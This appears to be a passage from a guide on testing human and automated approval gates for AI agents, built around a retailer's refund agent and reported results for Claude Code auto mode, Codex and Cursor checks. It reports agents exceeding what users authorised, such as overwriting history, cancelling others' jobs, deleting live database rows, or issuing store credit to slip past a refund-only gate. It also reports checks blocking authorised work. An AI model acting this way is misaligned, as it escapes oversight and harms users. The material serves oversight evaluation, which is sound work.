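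Tying pay to the number of seeds caught would encourage reviewers to refuse anything unusual. A better use of the results is to show reviewers, at the end of a shift, which seeds they missed and what evidence would have exposed them.

### Reading the result

Suppose the reviewers catch 40 of 50 seeded errors. The estimated catch rate is 80%, but another 50 seeds would probably give a slightly different figure. For a share *p* caught out of *n* seeds, a standard formula by the statistician Edwin Wilson gives the 95% range:

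( *p* + 1.92/*n* ± 1.96 × √( *p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + 0.96/*n*² ) ) / (1 + 3.84/*n*).

| Seeds | Caught | 95% range for the catch rate |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 8 | 49% to 94% |
| 50 | 40 | 67% to 89% |
| 200 | 160 | 74% to 85% |

The results from 50 seeds are enough to justify reviewing the flagged refunds, where the break-even catch rate is about 15% even with two reviewers on duty all day. They are also evidence against reviewing the other 800, which would save more than it costs only if reviewers caught more than about 89% of the errors. But if five reviewers shared the 50 seeds, each would see ten, too few to tell a good reviewer from a mediocre one. The range also accounts only for chance, not for the seeds being easier to catch than real errors.

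A higher catch rate may just mean that reviewers have become stricter. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) treats monitoring as a signal detection task. Signal detection theory separates people's ability to tell good cases from bad ones from their willingness to raise an alarm. Its usual measure of ability is

*d*′ = *z*(*c*) − *z*(*r*),

where *z* converts a percentage into a position on the bell curve, in standard deviations from the middle. Guessing scores zero.

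In the comparison of four approval screens, *d*′ was about 1.3 with the plain prompt and 1.8 with the linked evidence, so people with the evidence were better at telling good requests from bad ones and also refused more. In the Australian experiment on checking AI answers, *d*′ was about 2.0 with the full article and 1.8 with the AI's explanation, so most of the gap in catch rates arose because people were more willing to accept answers when they saw the explanation.

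### Errors that never reach a reviewer

To test the risk score that decides which refunds enter the review queue, the retailer has to examine a random sample of refunds that went out without review, because seeds in the queue don't test that score. Checking 40 a day for ten days would cost $800 at the usual $2 each.

Suppose the sample of 400 contains five wrong refunds, or 1.25%. That rate suggests that about ten of the 800 refunds nobody reviews each day are wrong, with a 95% range of about four to 23. The reviewers stop 16.8 of the 21 wrong refunds they see each day, or 80%, but the gate as a whole stops only 54% of the daily total of about 31.

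The people checking the sample make mistakes too. If they catch only 80% of the errors, the true figure is closer to 12 or 13 a day. The checkers should have more than three minutes per case, and the retailer should update the result when customers' banks later report fraud. Jarmak also recommends sampling extra cases where the automatic selection is likely to fail, such as refunds for a new type of product. The retailer then has to weight the results to match its normal mix of refunds.

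Reviewing some unflagged cases can also catch errors that a score cannot detect. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) simulated reviews of US food-assistance payments. Even when the AI flagged every error it could detect, reviewing only the flagged cases brought 21 jurisdictions to the target, while adding ordinary review raised that number to 27.

### A person, an automated check or both

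An automated check is a second AI model or program that approves or blocks the agent's actions. Suppose this check costs almost nothing to run, catches 70% of wrong refunds and blocks 2% of correct ones. The reviewers catch 80% and refuse 5%, and their mistakes are independent of the check's. The daily results for the 200 flagged refunds would be as follows.

| Who decides | Human reviews | Wrong refunds stopped | Correct refunds refused | Daily gain |
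|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer alone | 200 | 16.8 | 9.0 | $2,870 |
| Check alone | 0 | 14.7 | 3.6 | $2,900 |
| Check first, then a reviewer sees what it allowed | 182 | 19.7 | 12.4 | $3,460 |
| Check first, then a reviewer sees what it blocked | 18 | 11.8 | 0.2 | $2,310 |

The check alone stops fewer errors than the reviewers alone, but it gains slightly more because nobody has to be paid. Using both, with a reviewer examining what the check allowed, gains the most, but only if the reviewer catches at least 36% of the errors the check missed. In Anthropic's trial with paid testers, people caught about 5% of them. The retailer should therefore run its seeded errors through the check first and test its reviewers on those it misses.

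Combining checkers can work well when they miss different errors. The best single system in Litvak's test found 71 of the 100 planted errors, and all the systems together found 93. But the test didn't count false alarms, which also accumulate when checkers are combined.

Sending reviewers only what the check blocked protects honest customers and exposes just 18 files a day, though it lets more wrong refunds through. OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, has a version of this. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes how a separate agent, instead of the user, decides whether Codex may act outside its restricted workspace. According to OpenAI's *Auto-review*, the user can approve the exact action this agent denied for a single retry, but the agent reviews the retry and can refuse again.

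### How well automated checks work

The measured accuracy of a check depends heavily on the actions in the test. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that auto mode blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary tool calls by the company's employees, but missed 17% of 52 real actions where the agent went beyond what the user wanted. With so few cases, the true miss rate could easily be anywhere from 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the check identified the danger but wrongly classed the action as approved by the user. For example, a request to "clean up" a code change doesn't give permission to overwrite the project's history.

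Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) independently tested auto mode in *Measuring the Permission Gate*, using AmPermBench, a set of 128 deliberately ambiguous requests. In one, the user asks the agent to cancel old computing jobs, but similar jobs belong to other people. Auto mode let through 81% of the unsafe actions. Many were direct edits to project files, which it allows without checking. It still missed 70% of the unsafe actions it did check, and it blocked about a fifth of all safe actions.

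These results don't contradict Anthropic's, because the requests were designed to be hard. The study used one model and made-up server-administration tasks, and Anthropic has strengthened the check since April 2026. *SteerBench-Work* adds that blocking a safe action can be reasonable when it is unclear what the user allowed. No people judged the same actions, so nobody knows whether people would have done better.

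The file edits suggest a weakness that a human gate can also have. If the retailer's gate covers only the refund tool, its agent might issue store credit instead, and no reviewer would see it.

Checks can also err by holding up authorised work. Pochampally notes that models in *SteerBench-Work* did this far more often than they allowed unsafe work. A company therefore has to test a check on its own agent's actions.

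Anthropic has also compared auto mode with manual approval in real use. It examined sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, from accounts that had agreed to share data. A model rated how much harm each session did and how clearly the user had asked for it. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a live database, appeared in 6.3% of manually approved sessions and 2.4% of auto mode sessions.

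This is better evidence than a laboratory test in one respect, because the users had their own projects at stake. But users weren't assigned to the two modes at random, and those who chose auto mode may have had different tasks. The percentages also depend on how many sessions the safety systems flagged. Suppose 10,000 sessions in each mode included 63 harmful ones, all flagged. If the systems flagged 1,000 manual sessions in total and 2,625 auto mode sessions, the rates would be 6.3% and 2.4% even though harm was equally common in both modes. Anthropic doesn't report the number of sessions or how often the grading model was wrong. And since many users approve by reflex, the comparison is weak evidence of how well a careful reviewer would do.

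Cursor, another coding tool, has published figures on how often its check interrupts users. *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review*, by Gomes and McPeak, reports that the check blocks about 4% of the actions it examines. The agent often finds a safer way to continue, so only about 7% of chats include an interruption for the user. Some business customers had previously seen roughly 40% of their actions blocked. The check rarely interrupts users, but the figures don't include how many dangerous actions it misses.

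Cursor's developers also ran the same test cases repeatedly. If the check allowed an action six times and blocked it four times, they usually found that the check's instructions were unclear. A retailer could look for unclear refund rules the same way.

### Keep, narrow, redesign or replace

With these measurements, the retailer can decide what to do with its gate.

1. **Confirm that a refusal stops the action.** If it doesn't, repair the software before testing the reviewers. Jarmak recommends removing a gate that can't be shown to give reviewers control and the evidence they need.
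2. **Decide whether the decision needs a person.** If it does, replacing the reviewers is not an option, however well an automated check performs.
3. **Compare the catch rate with the break-even rate.** Keep the gate if the whole 95% range is above break-even. If the range includes the break-even rate, run more seeds.
4. **Narrow the gate if some reviews lose money.** At an 80% catch rate, reviewing a type of refund costs more than it saves when fewer than 1.25% of those refunds are wrong. The retailer can stop reviewing that type and keep checking a small random sample.
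5. **Redesign the gate if reviewers miss too much.** If everyone misses the same seed, the screen may lack the evidence or the rule may be unclear. If misses increase late in the shift, the workload is a more likely cause. Test the new design with new seeds, since reviewers may remember the old ones.
6. **Replace the reviewers if a check does at least as well for the money.** Test both on the same wrong and correct refunds, then let the check make decisions for a few weeks without acting on them. After the switch, keep sampling its decisions and keep enough trained people to take over if it fails.

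The developers of a check shouldn't see all the test cases in advance. When Apollo Research, an AI safety company, tested auto mode with synthetic attacks, it shared some with Anthropic and withheld others. Anthropic then improved the check. The new version caught about half of the withheld attacks that the old one had missed, and missed about 2% of those the old one had caught.

A new model, refund policy or approval screen can change any of these results, so the retailer should repeat the test after each major change.

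### Decisions that still need a person

Some decisions need a person because the agent's operator isn't authorized to automate them. If the retailer's rules reserve refunds above $5,000 for a manager, an automated check can confirm that the manager approved a refund but can't approve it. A person is also needed when the right answer depends on what a user wants and the user hasn't said.

Reviewers may know things that aren't in the system, such as that the warehouse has flooded, but this justifies a gate only if it happens often. If the same fact keeps changing their decisions, the retailer should add it to the agent's data.

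The law also requires a person to be involved in some decisions, and a token review doesn't count. If the people reviewing these decisions fail a seeded test, the company has to give them more time, better evidence or fewer cases.

High stakes can also justify human review even where an automated check does better on average. By November 12, 2026, auto mode was the default for interactive sessions on every Claude Code plan, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), though Anthropic still advises users to review high-stakes production changes themselves. An engineer who makes two such changes a week has time to study each one, unlike a user who answers hundreds of prompts a day.
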